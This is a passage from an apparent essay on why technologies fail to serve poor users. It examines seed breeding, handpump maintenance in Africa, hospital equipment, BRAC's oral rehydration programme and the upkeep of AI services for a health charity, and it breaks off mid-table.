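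To see whether mismatch stops seeds from travelling, they used a register with 458,034 entries, covering 236,529 distinct plant varieties protected in one or more of 62 countries. They treated the country where a variety first appeared as its origin and counted its later registrations elsewhere. They then compared different crops within the same pair of countries, which rules out explanations such as distance, language or wealth, since these are the same for every crop. For a typical crop and pair of countries, mismatch reduced the transfer of varieties by about 30%. The effect came almost entirely from mismatch with the few countries that breed the most varieties. (Many African countries are missing from the register, but separate data on seed use in Africa point the same way.)

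Farmers also grew less of a crop where its local pests differed from those in the leading breeding countries. When the mismatch was one standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher, output was 0.43 standard deviations lower. Places with unfamiliar pests might just be bad places to grow the crop, so Moscona and Sastry adjusted for natural growing conditions. They also looked at what happened when the centres of research moved. In the 1960s and 1970s, the Green Revolution shifted some breeding to tropical regions. Output then expanded in places whose pests resembled those of the new centres, although the land had not changed.

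Moscona and Sastry could not observe the final figure directly, so they built a model of farmers and inventors and set it to reproduce the measured effect on output. They then calculated what each country would produce if researchers knew as much about neglected pests as about the favoured ones. In the 2022 version, the gap between the more and less productive countries shrank by 15%. They call this scenario intentionally extreme. Even on the newer estimate, at least 80% of the differences in productivity between countries have other causes.

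More than half of private agricultural research happens in North America, and most countries in sub-Saharan Africa have none. This could be because companies neglect customers who can't pay, but the economists' main model explains it by differences in knowledge. In that model, research on a pest is cheaper where other people nearby already study it, because they can share test fields, plant material and expertise. The economists also built a version in which inventors pursue markets where patents are enforced. It makes similar predictions, though they think the knowledge version fits their results somewhat better.

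The crop data show that invention follows the problems of rich countries, but they don't show why. They do narrow what "lack of knowledge" can mean. Seed companies already know that the stalk borer exists. The missing knowledge would take years of research, which somebody would have to pay for.

### Good intentions and the wrong bean

We might expect public breeders to do better, since they don't need to profit from poor farmers. Puerto's *New seeds, better seeds?* describes a trial with 800 small-scale bean farmers in Costa Rica that tested what happens when breeders choose on farmers' behalf. The national breeding programme had spent seven years developing drought-tolerant beans. It had several candidates but by custom would release only one for the entire country.

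Half of the farmers first grew the candidate beans on their own land. Their preferences were spread fairly evenly, with no majority favourite. Puerto then sold seed, offering some farmers the variety that had suited them in the trials and others the one the breeders recommended. Take-up of the recommended bean was 18 percentage points (41%) lower, and the gap was wider on farms further from the breeders' lab. The preferred variety yielded 31% more than the farmers' usual beans, while the recommended variety showed no gain. Farmers didn't use more fertiliser or labour on the new plots, so the better match probably explains the higher yield. The yield comparison covers only farmers who chose to buy, so it is less reliable than the take-up result.

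Trials on the farmers' own land revealed knowledge that the farmers had and the breeders lacked. Puerto blames weak competition for the breeders' failure to run such trials before settling on one bean for everybody. Where seed markets are informal or incomplete, no rival takes customers away from a breeder whose variety does well on the research station but badly on farms. This sounds plausible, but his experiment did not test it, because it varied the seed on offer and not the number of suppliers. The cost of adapting a bean to each area could also explain why breeders offered only one. Comparing regions that have one seed supplier with regions that have several would help to settle the question.

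### When the designers knew

Kerala's ration-card system was widely used but missed its objectives, and its designers' ignorance of distant users is a poor explanation for that failure. In August 2010, just before the system replaced paper forms, an estimated 600,000 applications were stuck, and households without a valid card could not buy subsidised food. The delay arose mainly in one office in the capital, where a small staff handled applications from the whole state.

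The following month the government launched the new system. People could now apply online at public computer centres instead of queuing at a local office, and they received a receipt with an expected delivery date. Their applications then went to the same office in the capital, which had changed very little and was still overloaded. People often waited long past the date on the receipt.

Masiero, who conducted 126 interviews in Kerala, found no support for the idea that the designers didn't know where the delay was, because they were based near the department that ran the office and cooperated closely with it. Less technologically advanced states already used software for the office work, and Kerala could have afforded it. She concluded that the reason was mostly political. State elections were due in 2011, and voters could see and use a new way to apply but wouldn't have seen a faster back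 office.

An earlier article, *Design-intentionality gaps* (Masiero, 2012), argued that Heeks's design-reality gap explains why people leave a system unused but not why a system that people do use fails to deliver. For the second kind of failure, Masiero proposed looking for a gap between the design and the purpose it was meant to serve. If her political reading of the Kerala case is right, the system had two purposes. It did badly at the official one, issuing ration cards faster, and reasonably well at giving the government something to show. The designers already had enough information about applicants, so having more would not have helped the applicants.

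Masiero infers the electoral motive from timing and from ruling out the alternatives, and does not quote an official who admits to it. The central office's staff also largely didn't follow the guidelines for computerising it, and nobody had trained them in the software. Ordinary neglect of a dull administrative job could have produced the same result as a plan to impress voters, though neglect of a known problem is still a matter of incentives.

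### Where AI developers get their users, text and money

AI developers tend to get both knowledge and income from the same people. The September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index* report (Anthropic, 2025) put the United States at about 22% of all use of the company's chatbot Claude and India at about 7%. Per working-age person, use in Singapore was more than four times the world average, while use in India was about a quarter of the average. ChatGPT had a broader user base. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reported about 700 million weekly users by July 2025 and especially fast growth in low- and middle-income countries. Use has probably spread further since.

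Revenue was less evenly distributed across countries than use. In August 2025, Appfigures, a company that estimates app sales, attributed about 14% of all downloads of ChatGPT's mobile app to India and about 10% to the United States. By its estimate, Americans had provided about 38% of the app's revenue. These figures exclude subscriptions bought on the web and contracts with businesses.

Training text is uneven across languages too. In 2025 English accounted for more than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and Hindi for roughly 0.2%, though hundreds of millions of people speak it. The people who grade models' answers are a partial exception. Developers publish little about them, but when Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI surveyed 19 of their raters, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. The raters' knowledge of life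 in Manila or Dhaka did not necessarily reach the model, because they followed OpenAI's instructions on what counted as a good answer.

India is the most useful case here because people there use AI models heavily but bring developers comparatively little revenue. If developers mainly lack knowledge, all those conversations should help models fit Indian users better. If they lack incentives, improvement should follow revenue and India should lag. But current revenue understates what Indian users are worth to a company that hopes they will pay later, which weakens the comparison. OpenAI began selling a subscription there for 399 rupees a month (under $5) in August 2025, and a few months later offered a year of it free.

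Conversation records also give developers only limited knowledge. The record of the nurse's conversation about the feverish child includes her question and the model's answer, but usually not what was in her medicine cupboard or whether the child recovered. Developers who read it are in much the same position as the engineer on the telephone, before he saw the screws.

Moscona and Sastry's model suggests why a lack of interest in distant users could matter less for AI than for seeds. Leaving aside natural growing conditions, it treats the quality of a seed as

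quality = A^α × B^(1−α),

where A is the general quality of the plant, B is its average protection against the pests present locally, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on general quality. With α close to 1, a better plant is better nearly everywhere, and it hardly matters whose pests the breeders studied. With α close to 0, nearly everything depends on local protection. A developer who improves a model's reasoning for American programmers probably also improves its arithmetic when the nurse calculates a dose. The same work may do nothing about its assumption that she can refer the child to a hospital. Nobody has estimated α for AI systems, and it surely differs between tasks.

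### What better data alone would change

Suppose a charity gave every major developer an accurate record of ten thousand consultations in rural clinics, including the drugs in stock and what happened to each patient. If developers lacked only knowledge, their later models would give these clinics noticeably better answers, even though the clinics pay little or nothing. If they lacked an incentive, they would leave most of the record unused, or use it only where it also helped paying customers. Masiero's argument suggests a third possibility, in which developers improve whatever looks good in an announcement without addressing the nurse's real difficulty.

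A disappointing result would be hard to interpret, because the developers might not care or might have the wrong kind of knowledge. In the factory study, only five of the 22 surprises came from existing facts that the designers lacked. Funders could separate these possibilities better by varying data and money independently. They could randomly divide a few dozen occupations or regions that bring in little revenue into four groups. Developers would get good data on one group, a payment for measured improvement on another, both for a third and neither for the last. If payment alone worked as well as payment with data, developers could evidently find out what they needed once they had a reason to. If data alone worked, they had been willing but uninformed. Because the same model serves all four groups, improvements for one would carry over to the others and make the differences look smaller.

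Developers could provide an easier test from their own records of when they first confirmed each fault and when they fixed it. Once they have confirmed a fault, they can't claim to be unaware of it, although they may still not understand its cause. If faults that mainly affect non-paying users stay open much longer than equally difficult faults that affect large customers, the delay is more likely due to incentives than to a lack of knowledge.

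Outsiders could compare people who pay a lot but are poorly documented with people who pay little but are well documented. A commodity trader may pay a lot for an AI system although little of what he does appears on the public web. An unemployed English speaker in Ohio pays nothing, but lives in one of the most written-about countries in the world. Better service for the trader would suggest that money matters more than available knowledge, and better service for the Ohioan would suggest the opposite. The comparison is slightly biased towards the knowledge explanation, because the Ohioan also benefits from whatever developers do for her richer neighbours.

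## What keeps a technology working after it arrives?

Even a pump that suits its village wears out. When it does, somebody has to notice, find the money, get the part and make the repair. Downtime, the share of time a technology is out of service, depends on how often the pump breaks and how long these steps take. Researchers have studied both more closely for handpumps than for most technologies that aid agencies hand over.

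### One handpump in four

About 184 million people in rural sub-Saharan Africa rely on handpumps. *Functionality of handpump water supplies* (2019) estimates that the region had 680,000 handpumps in 2015, of which 175,000, or 26%, did not work. Foster, Furey and colleagues gathered inventories and reports from 38 countries, preferring national ones, and adjusted for missing areas and for the different years of the counts.

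The older figure of 36%, which the Rural Water Supply Network published in 2009, had circulated for almost a decade. It came from various experts' estimates for 20 countries. Some of these seem to date from 2000 to 2005, and nobody could check the estimates because they weren't based on public sources. So the drop from 36% to 26% doesn't show that maintenance improved. *Screening Communal Water Point Functionality and Nominal Capacity in Rural Nigeria* (2026) still gives the usual range as a quarter to a third.

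The newer estimate has weaknesses too. Countries defined a broken pump differently, and one large database counts a pump as working if it gives any water on the day of the visit. Surveyors also miss pumps that people have dismantled or forgotten. Foster and colleagues therefore think most of their country figures are too low. The share of pumps counted as broken ranges from 11% in Burkina Faso to 58% in Burundi, where the count covered only 229 pumps.

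A one-day count can't distinguish pumps that break often from pumps that break once and then wait months for a mechanic. The two problems may need different remedies.

### Why pumps break, and why they stay broken

In *Connecting narratives and numbers*, MacAllister, Whaley and colleagues (2026) studied 145 boreholes with handpumps in Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda. At each one they took the pump apart, checked the pipes for corrosion, lowered a camera down the hole and tested how easily water flowed in from the surrounding rock. Social scientists spent two days with the users and scored things like money, leadership, skills and access to spare parts. The researchers then looked for the factors that best explained the previous year's breakdowns and downtime.

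A third of the pumps had not broken down in the past year, while about half had been out of service for more than four weeks in total. Whether a pump had broken down at all depended mainly on physical and technical factors such as its condition, the construction of the borehole and the local groundwater, while social factors such as demand on the pump, the community's finances and the availability of spares affected whether it had been out of service for more than four weeks.

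The division isn't perfectly clean, since groundwater conditions also affected, for instance, how long the most recent breakdown had lasted. The samples were small (70 pumps for the yearly downtime result), and users supplied the figures from memory. The team chose sites to cover every grade of performance, so the sites don't represent the three countries. The main result still makes sense, because a badly sited borehole will strain any pump but can't explain why a worn seal takes two months to replace.

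More surprisingly, pumps with a poorly working system for collecting money broke down more often than pumps with no formal system, and the same was true of outside support. MacAllister and colleagues suggest that people who expect no help may fix small faults quickly themselves.

### The trouble with village committees

Since the 1980s, donors and governments have mostly left pump upkeep to the villagers. This was reasonable, since the people who drink from a pump have the strongest interest in keeping it working. Engineers designed the Afridev, now the standard handpump in Malawi, so that villagers could lift out its main underground parts without pulling up the heavy pipes.

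An easier repair still costs money. *Barriers to handpump serviceability in Malawi* (Truslove et al., 2020) examined records of 21,997 Afridevs. Some part of an Afridev needs replacing every year, and users in Malawi are supposed to pay the full cost, but committees seldom replace parts before they fail. Where users paid a monthly fee, 78% of pumps worked fully and 3% gave no water. Where they paid nothing, the figures were 65% and 13%. Villages that collect a monthly fee are probably better organised in other ways, so the fee may not account for the whole difference. Donors and charities pay most of the cost of larger repairs, according to *Behaviors and trends toward routine maintenance and major repairs of Afridev handpumps* (Truslove et al., 2021).

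*From Rights to Results in Rural Water Services* (2014), an Oxford University study of Kyuso, a dry district in Kenya, shows why saving for repairs is hard. At 78% of the water pumps, users had put nothing aside, so the committee began collecting money only after a breakdown. Raising the money delayed repairs in 40% of cases, by 18 days on average. The bills were also unpredictable. In one year, 30% of the pumps needed no repair, while the rest cost between $54 and $649 each to fix. When asked to choose between ways of organising maintenance, users liked management by their own community least.

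### The Kenyan repair service

The Oxford team responded by pooling the risk of breakdown across many pumps, as an insurer pools risk across houses. During 2013 it ran a free repair service for 66 handpumps in Kyuso. A transmitter inside each handle recorded the pump's use and reported it by text message. A mechanic with a motorbike and a stock of common spare parts did the repairs.

The team monitored data from some of the pumps and sent the mechanic when one seemed to have failed. For the others, it waited for users to call a number on a sticker.

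| | Repairs | Mean days to repair | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the service, at 21 pumps | 48 | 27 | 6 |
| During the trial, team watching the data | 74 | 2.0 | 1 |
| During the trial, users calling | 37 | 3.7 | 3 |

The mean repair time across the trial was 2.6 days, but repairs took only 3.7 days even where nobody was watching the data. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from having a mechanic ready, with parts in stock and no bill to argue over. People usually describe the result as a success for sensors, and SDSN TReNDS's *Handpump Data Improves Water Access* presents it that way. The table does make the stickers look somewhat better than they were, because it leaves out any days before someone reported the fault, and at least eight of the stickers had disappeared by the end.

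The 27-day average is also easy to misread, because most of it comes from the 7% of breakdowns that had lasted a year or more. The typical breakdown went from six days to one. That is a smaller improvement than tenfold, though the very long failures did people the most harm.

### The same pump, working more of the year

The effect on downtime follows from one multiplication:

days out of service per year = breakdowns per year × average days to repair.

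Pumps in Kyuso broke down about twice a year. At 27 days per repair, that means 54 days a year without water, or 15% of the year. At three days per repair, it means six days, or less than 2%. This difference comes from faster repairs, not better pumps. The survey before the trial found 2.3 breakdowns per pump per year, and the mechanic made 2.1 repair visits per pump during the trial. Without faster repairs, cutting 54 days to six would require a pump that broke down only once every four and a half years.

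The Oxford study also uses 27 days as the yearly downtime per pump, which it calls a conservative baseline. By that measure, downtime fell from 27 days to about six. Later figures fit the larger drop better. The Water Services Maintenance Trust Fund (2022) reports that in Kitui, the county that includes Kyuso, handpumps under community management worked on 86% of days and professionally maintained ones on 99%, or about 51 and 4 days out of service a year.

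None of this comes from a randomised trial. The Kyuso trial had no control group and compared villagers' recollections of one year with a mechanic's records of another. The trust fund reports the results of a service it exists to pay for, and the pumps in its comparison belong to communities that chose to join. But the change is very large, and Thomson (2021) found that a similar service in Kwale, on the Kenyan coast, also cut average downtime to less than three days. It is hard to think of another cause that would have sped up repairs that much in both places. The evidence is much weaker on whether the service can last, because that depends on who pays.

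### Who pays for the mechanic

After the free year, 91% of the communities whose pumps the mechanic had repaired said they would pay in advance for the service. But when a Kenyan company, FundiFix, began charging for it in 2015, users of only 22 of the 66 pumps signed up at first. Goodall and Katilu report in *FundiFix* that those who joined paid 89% of their monthly fees in the first six months.

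The fee is about $10 a month for each group of users, and the company has found it can't collect much more. Fees cover only 10 to 20% of local running costs. Foreign aid and research grants filled most of the gap at first. By 2021 companies were covering most of it: a titanium mine, a seller of essential oils, and a German retailer that matches its sales of bottled water. They pay after the trust fund has checked the results. By 2022 neither the national government nor the counties had put any money into the fund, although a water bill in Kitui would have created a similar public fund.

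The subsidy is about $1 per person per year, which is cheap compared with most public services. It is also fragile, because mines close and a county without a mine has to find another funder.

### Servicing pumps before they fail

FundiFix reduces the second number in the multiplication, and regular servicing should reduce the first. For *Keep the Water Flowing*, Zhai, Parker and colleagues worked with charities that maintain pumps in Malawi, Ethiopia and the Central African Republic to estimate how much servicing would help. They used about 47,000 records to calculate how likely a pump is to be broken a given number of months after its last service. They grouped nearby pumps into clusters and used a computer model to choose which cluster the mechanics should visit next. On each visit, the mechanics repair the broken pumps and replace cheap, fast-wearing parts in the rest.

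In the model, downtime fell by 41% on average, and by 7% to 62% across nine cases. Costs fell in Malawi and Ethiopia but rose by 16 to 19% in the Central African Republic. Servicing accounts for only part of the gain. In the Central African area of Berbérati, adding servicing to the charity's existing schedule removed about 4,100 days of downtime, and a better schedule removed another 4,900. The smallest gains were in Malawi in 2022, apparently because the charity had by then trained villagers to do more repairs themselves. These results come from a computer model in which every pump works perfectly after a visit, and no mechanic has yet followed its schedule in a trial.

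Breakdowns look much less common in this study than one pump in four. Reported breakdowns never exceeded 15% of pumps in the Malawian data or 20% in the Ethiopian data. Recorded downtime works out to about 15% of all pump-days in one Malawian area in 2019, and 6% in Berbérati in 2022. The main reason is that every pump in this study had a charity looking after it, whereas Foster and colleagues also counted pumps that nobody maintained. Zhai and colleagues also removed abandoned pumps from the Malawian records.

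The paper cites a 2009 source for its figure of over 50,000 broken handpumps in the region. In March 2026, the same researchers wrote in allAfrica that at least 100,000 were broken, out of a total of 500,000 to 1.3 million. Both figures are minimums, so neither contradicts the estimate of 175,000.

In the model, better information about which pumps are broken hardly reduces downtime when a charity's main concern is saving money, which supports the doubt raised by the Kyuso stickers. Zhai and colleagues advise such charities to spend on parts and mechanics before call centres.

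### Hospital equipment

People often say that 40% of the medical equipment in poor countries is out of service. The best source for this figure is a 2011 study by Lora Perry and Robert Malkin, who combined inventories covering 112,040 items and found that 38.3% did not work. National figures ranged from under 1% to 47%, and differences in maintenance alone are unlikely to explain so wide a range. Countries probably also differed in what they listed, and in whether a machine stayed on the list after staff had moved it to a storeroom. The average also counts a broken set of scales the same as a broken X-ray machine.

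Some equipment can't work in the place it is sent to. In 2000 a teaching hospital in the Gambia accepted a donation of oxygen concentrators, machines that draw oxygen from the air for patients who can't breathe well. Stephen Howie and colleagues later found that the machines were built for a different mains voltage and frequency. A transformer can correct the voltage but not the frequency, so no amount of care would have kept them running. The designers had assumed one country's electricity supply, and neither the donor nor the hospital caught the mismatch in time.

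Most faults were more ordinary. In 2010 Malkin and Allison Keane reported on 2,529 broken devices at 60 hospitals in 11 countries. Engineers and engineering students tried to fix each one using only materials they could find locally, and returned 1,821 (72%) to service. A quarter of the successful repairs needed only proper installation or user training. Others involved plumbing, motors or power supplies. Fixing two-thirds of the broken devices required only skills from a list of 107 basic ones, far less than a trained biomedical technician knows.

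This undermines the usual explanation that hospitals lack spare parts and experts. It doesn't prove that local staff would have done as well, because the visiting engineers had time set aside for repairs and hospital technicians often don't. A device also counted as fixed once it went back into use, so some may have failed again soon after the engineers left.

### What breaks in an AI system

A language model has no parts that wear out, so a stored copy will behave in five years much as it does today. A service built on it fails because something around the model changes, and the people who make the change are usually thinking of other customers.

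Suppose a health charity runs a messaging service for the nurse from the earlier sections. The charity rents a model from a large developer, has tuned it on a few thousand good answers in her two languages, and has connected it to the national treatment guidelines.

A developer's update to an AI model can break services that rely on it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same 50 programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of answers that a computer could run without editing fell from 52% to 10%, because the newer version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. A human reader would hardly notice the marks, but any service that passed the code straight to another program would have stopped working. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that this change in behaviour didn't mean the model had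 become less capable. Developers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which prevents such failures until the developer retires that version.

When a company retires a model, users can lose the work they did to adapt it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its older GPT-3 models the following January. Customers who had tuned those models on their own examples lost the tuned versions too, and had to repeat the tuning on a newer model, which they could do if they had kept the examples. A charity that had paid a contractor and kept only the finished model would have had to start again.

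Developers' policies give customers some warning. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also promised to keep the parameters of all such models for as long as the company exists. That makes it possible to revive a model later, but the nurse can't use it while it is in storage. Sixty days is plenty of time to change the name of a model in a program, but it is probably too short for a charity that needs clinicians to check several hundred answers in two languages and a ministry to approve the result.

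The people who use a chatbot directly may get less notice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after many complained. It withdrew the model again in February 2026 with about two weeks' warning, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Low use is a sensible reason to retire a model when a company has to maintain every model it offers, but even by the mid-2025 count, 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users is about 700,000 people. If an old model handled a minority language better than its successor, most of the people who depended on it could be among that 0.1%.

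Prices can change as well. In June 2025 Google simplified the pricing of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model as it left the preview stage. The price of input doubled to $0.30 per million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Output now cost $2.50 per million, which was less than before for customers who used the model with reasoning but about four times as much for those who used it without. The price of a short exchange without reasoning, with 1,000 tokens in and 300 out, rose from about $0.00033 to $0.00105. That is still tiny, but a charity with a fixed budget could afford only a third as many conversations. The price of a given level of ability has mostly fallen quickly, but the charity benefits only if someone has time to switch to a cheaper model and test it.

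Internet connections fail too. In March 2024, damage to several undersea cables off Côte d'Ivoire disrupted the internet in about a dozen African countries, and full repairs took weeks. People who lose their connection can't use a hosted model, however well it suits them.

Local facts also go out of date. The health ministry may change its first choice of malaria drug, or the nearest hospital may close its maternity ward. A model's training text stops at an official cut-off date, but in *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues found that its knowledge of a subject can end well before then, because recent collections of web pages contain a lot of old material. Connecting the model to current documents helps if somebody keeps them up to date and the model follows them. In March 2024 the news site The Markup tested a chatbot that New York City had set up to advise businesses, and reported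 that it was telling them shops could refuse cash, although the city itself had banned this in 2020.

### Who can notice the fault, and who can fix it

| What changes | Who is likely to notice first | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model and its answers shift | The deployer, if it reruns its own test questions; otherwise users, perhaps much later | The deployer, by returning to a dated version or rewriting its instructions; the developer, if the update itself is at fault |
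| The developer retires the model | The deployer, from the notice | The deployer, by tuning and testing a replacement |
| The price rises | The deployer, from the bill | The deployer, with a cheaper model or more money |
| The connection fails | Users, immediately | The network company; the deployer can only prepare a fallback, such as a small model on the phone |
| A local fact changes | Health workers and local officials | The deployer, by correcting the documents |

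The nurse notices some of these faults but can't repair any of them, whereas a village with a spanner and a new seal could at least try to repair its pump. A deployer that runs a downloaded model avoids forced updates and retirement but has to maintain its own computers, which may be no easier than maintaining a pump.

The most dangerous faults are those in which the service goes on answering. When a pump breaks, no water comes out and everyone knows. If an update makes the service slightly worse at converting a child's weight into a dose, the answers arrive as promptly as before. The earlier multiplication then needs another term:

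days of bad service per year = faults per year × (days until someone notices + days to repair).

Suppose two such faults occur each year, and each goes unnoticed for 60 days and then takes one day to repair. That makes 122 days of bad advice, and even instant repairs would remove only two of them. If the charity ran a set of local test questions every week and caught both faults that way, each would go unnoticed for about three and a half days on average, and the total would drop to nine days. Detecting faults quickly therefore matters far more here than it did in Kyuso. But the test questions have to cover the right subjects, because a question about malaria drugs won't reveal a mistake about doses. User reports could catch some of the faults that the questions miss.

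Someone also needs the time and authority to act on the test results. Like the village committees, a small charity faces costs that are close to zero for months and then arrive all at once, when a developer retires a model or changes its prices. A grant that pays only for building the service doesn't cover these costs. Several charities could share an engineer and a common set of tests, much as the villages in Kyuso shared a mechanic. That would spread the cost, but somebody would still have to pay what users can't.

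## What did the successful transfers do differently?

The Kenyan repair service cut downtime without changing the pumps, whereas engineers in Zimbabwe have been changing their pump since the 1930s. Their Bush Pump is one of three well-documented successes. The others are a salt-and-sugar drink that Bangladeshi mothers give to children with diarrhoea, and M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone. Users of all three did things the makers hadn't expected, and the makers changed their plans in response. But each technology had some part that users could not safely alter.

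### A pump that works with bolts missing

Tommy Murgatroyd designed the first Bush Pump in 1933, in what was then Rhodesia. Peter Morgan, a microbiologist working for the Zimbabwean government, later redesigned it, and in 1989 his "B" type became one of the country's two standard handpumps. By early 1998 Zimbabwe had about 32,000 Bush Pumps of all types. Marianne de Laet and Annemarie Mol (2000), in *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump*, call it a "fluid" technology, meaning that it has no single correct form and can keep working, more or less well, when people alter it or lose parts. They argue that an "adaptable, flexible and responsive" object may survive better in difficult places than a rigid one.

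Villagers who couldn't get a new leather seal cut one from an old tyre. Morgan saw pumps that had lost every bolt between the body and the base and still gave water, because the body was heavy enough to stay put. In one village people had pushed steel bars through the lever where the bolts should have been. Until then he had thought those bolts were essential. According to the manual, users should tighten the bolts regularly, but they often didn't, and the caretakers lost the spanners. So the designers fitted a main bolt that seldom needs tightening.

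Morgan also misjudged what people wanted. Replacing a worn seal in the standard pump meant lifting heavy pipes out of the well, which took a skilled crew. He designed a version whose piston villagers could pull up through the pipe, but this required a narrower cylinder, 50 mm across instead of 75 mm. Because the water raised depends on the square of the width, a stroke of the same length raised less than half as much. When he made a wider version with heavier pipes, he expected little demand because it would be harder to maintain, but he said everyone asked for it.

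Users had much less freedom with the concrete around the well. The instructions specify a slab 100 to 150 mm thick, a well lining that rises at least 500 mm above the ground, and a drain at least six metres long. These keep dirty surface water out. Researchers in Harare counted *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that indicates faecal contamination, in water from several kinds of source during the 1988 rainy season.

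| Source | Average *E. coli* per 100 ml | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly protected wells | 266 | 233 |
| Improved wells | 66 | 234 |
| Bucket pumps | 34 | 338 |
| Blair pumps (a light plastic handpump) | 26 | 248 |
| Bush Pumps | 6 | 281 |

In an earlier study, a single sample from a poorly sealed bucket pump raised the average for all the bucket pumps from about 11 bacteria per 100 ml to 17. The pump's slab had cracked, dirty water had got in from a nearby pit used for brickmaking, and the sample contained 1,600 bacteria per 100 ml.

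Villagers helped choose the site and drill the hole. UNICEF staff in Zimbabwe described women refusing to use wells that had plenty of clean water because the drillers hadn't consulted the *nganga*, a traditional authority who looks after sacred places and is sometimes the water diviner. Morgan's manuals tell installers to ask the local diviner first and to put the well at least 30 metres from latrines and cattle pens, so the village can choose any site that meets that requirement.

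Morgan never patented the pump, which he regarded as public property. For years only one factory made it, and people worried about what would happen when its director retired or died. By 1998 six companies were making it well and another six moderately well, which a patent might have prevented.

Morgan had no regular schedule of inspections and learned about problems haphazardly. He saw the lever with no bolts only because he was showing some pumps to a Swiss visitor. De Laet and Mol relied on manuals, factory visits and interviews with the pump's makers, officials and health workers. They interviewed no villagers about using the pump, and they say they haven't compared it with others. So their study is good evidence that the pump tolerates improvised repairs, but much weaker evidence that users were better off than they would have been with another pump.

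### When the state could no longer pay

Peter Redfield (2016) re-examined the story in *Fluid technologies* and found that it assumed the state would keep extending services to its villages. De Laet and Mol had described the pump as helping to build a new nation. Redfield contrasts it with the LifeStraw, a portable water filter whose makers didn't expect the state to extend services in this way. One of the company's staff told him that rural Kenya wasn't getting a municipal water system any time soon. Redfield doesn't report what became of the Bush Pumps, but other sources describe what happened to rural water in Zimbabwe.

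AMCOW's *Water Supply and Sanitation in Zimbabwe* (2011), an overview for African water ministers, describes a model system "collapsing within a decade". The government estimated that the share of rural people with safe water fell from 70% in 1990 to 40% in 2008. UN estimates show stagnation over the same period, and nobody had kept the official inventories up to date. Hyperinflation had made ministry budgets almost worthless, and villages depended on the central government to buy spare parts.

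In the early 2020s a minister told parliament that Zimbabwe had about 41,750 boreholes and that about 55% of them worked, according to a statement published by The Insider, a Zimbabwean news site. Across the region, about three quarters of handpumps worked. In Mwenezi district, officials told the news agency IPS that 26 of 46 boreholes had been out of order for 13 years. Repairing them would cost over $120,000, or about $4,600 each, which the state repair fund couldn't afford. These figures include boreholes with other pumps, but the Bush Pump was the national standard, so many of the broken pumps were probably Bush Pumps.

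Villages had to buy less because the pump could work with parts missing and they could make a seal from a tyre, but they still needed a supplier for parts such as the brass cylinder and 40 metres of steel pipe. A pump that tolerated fewer missing parts might well have done worse under the same government. Zimbabweans still use the design, and The Herald reported in 2024 that a presidential programme had fitted 1,715 boreholes with bush pumps. In Mutare district, the government and UNICEF have trained 96 village mechanics. According to NewsDay's *Her superpower is rural borehole repair*, one of them looks after 26 boreholes and usually gets $10 or $20 for a repair, but the programme doesn't pay her.

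### A hospital treatment in pinches and fistfuls

Diarrhoea kills mainly by draining the body of water and salt. The gut absorbs both much better when sugar is present, so a drink with the right proportions of all three can replace what the patient loses. Doctors first treated patients this way in 1968, and for most patients it works about as well as a drip. The World Health Organization (WHO) promoted packets of powder to mix with a litre of water.

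In rural Bangladesh, few homes had a litre container, fewer than 5% of women could read the instructions, and packets seldom reached the villages. BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, looked for a recipe that used what people already had, and settled on a three-finger pinch of salt and two scoops of *gur*, an unrefined brown sugar, in half a *seer* of water (467 ml). Cash (2021) reports in *Using Oral Rehydration Therapy (ORT) in the Community* that in a hospital trial, adults with mild or moderate diarrhoea did about as well on the home recipe as on the WHO's. Richard Cash helped to develop the original treatment and later co-wrote a book about BRAC's programme, so he is well informed but sympathetic to it.

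Too little salt makes the drink less effective, and too much can seriously harm a child. BRAC considered 30 to 99 millimoles of sodium per litre safe and effective, and 120 or more dangerous. The original recipe, one pinch of salt and two scoops of sugar, gave about 50. Early on, staff found that some women were swapping the numbers and using two pinches of salt with one scoop of sugar. That would give about 100, and a woman with a generous pinch could easily go past 120. BRAC changed the recipe to one pinch of salt and one fistful of sugar, so that swapping the numbers would make no difference.

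The amount of water mattered just as much, because halving it doubles the concentration of salt. BRAC's teachers brought a measuring cup, poured the right amount into whichever of the mother's own pots she preferred, and scratched a line at that level to show her how far to fill it.

*Evaluation of a Community Based Oral Rehydration Programme in Rural Bangladesh* (Chowdhury, 1986) reviews earlier trials elsewhere in which pinches had varied too much to be safe. BRAC therefore collected samples of the drink from mothers about a month after their lesson and had a laboratory analyse them. In the pilot, 87% were in the safe range and fewer than 1% were dangerous. In a few areas that BRAC checked three and six months after the lesson, just over 80% were safe and 2.5% were dangerous. If that 2.5% held for all 2.5 million households in the first phase of the national programme, more than 60,000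 of them would have mixed a dangerously salty drink when asked.

### Paying teachers for what mothers remembered

BRAC paid its teachers, all women, according to how much the mothers learned. A monitor who had no contact with the teachers visited a tenth of the mothers. In the pilot, a teacher earned 4 taka (about 27 US cents) for each mother who mixed the drink correctly and remembered all ten points of the lesson, 2 taka if the mother remembered seven to nine points, and 1 taka if she remembered fewer. If the mother couldn't mix the drink, the teacher earned nothing for her, even if the mother remembered every point.

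About a third of the mothers earned the top grade and nearly all the others earned the next one, so teachers averaged about 2.7 taka per mother. A teacher whose mothers all earned the top grade would have made about 50% more. Cash says this gave the teachers a reason to suggest better ways of teaching. BRAC also cut the lesson from ten points to seven after finding that women struggled to remember some of them, such as how diarrhoea spreads.

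The programme visited 12 million households in ten years. The first phase cost $1.8 million, or about 70 cents per household. By the end, over 90% of mothers knew about the drink and could make it. But teachers earned nothing extra when a mother gave it to a sick child, and at first use was much lower than knowledge. The size of this gap depends on which cases one counts.

| Source of the figure | Cases counted | Share treated |
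|---|---|---|
| BRAC survey a month after teaching, early 1980s | All episodes of diarrhoea | 17%, with the home-made drink |
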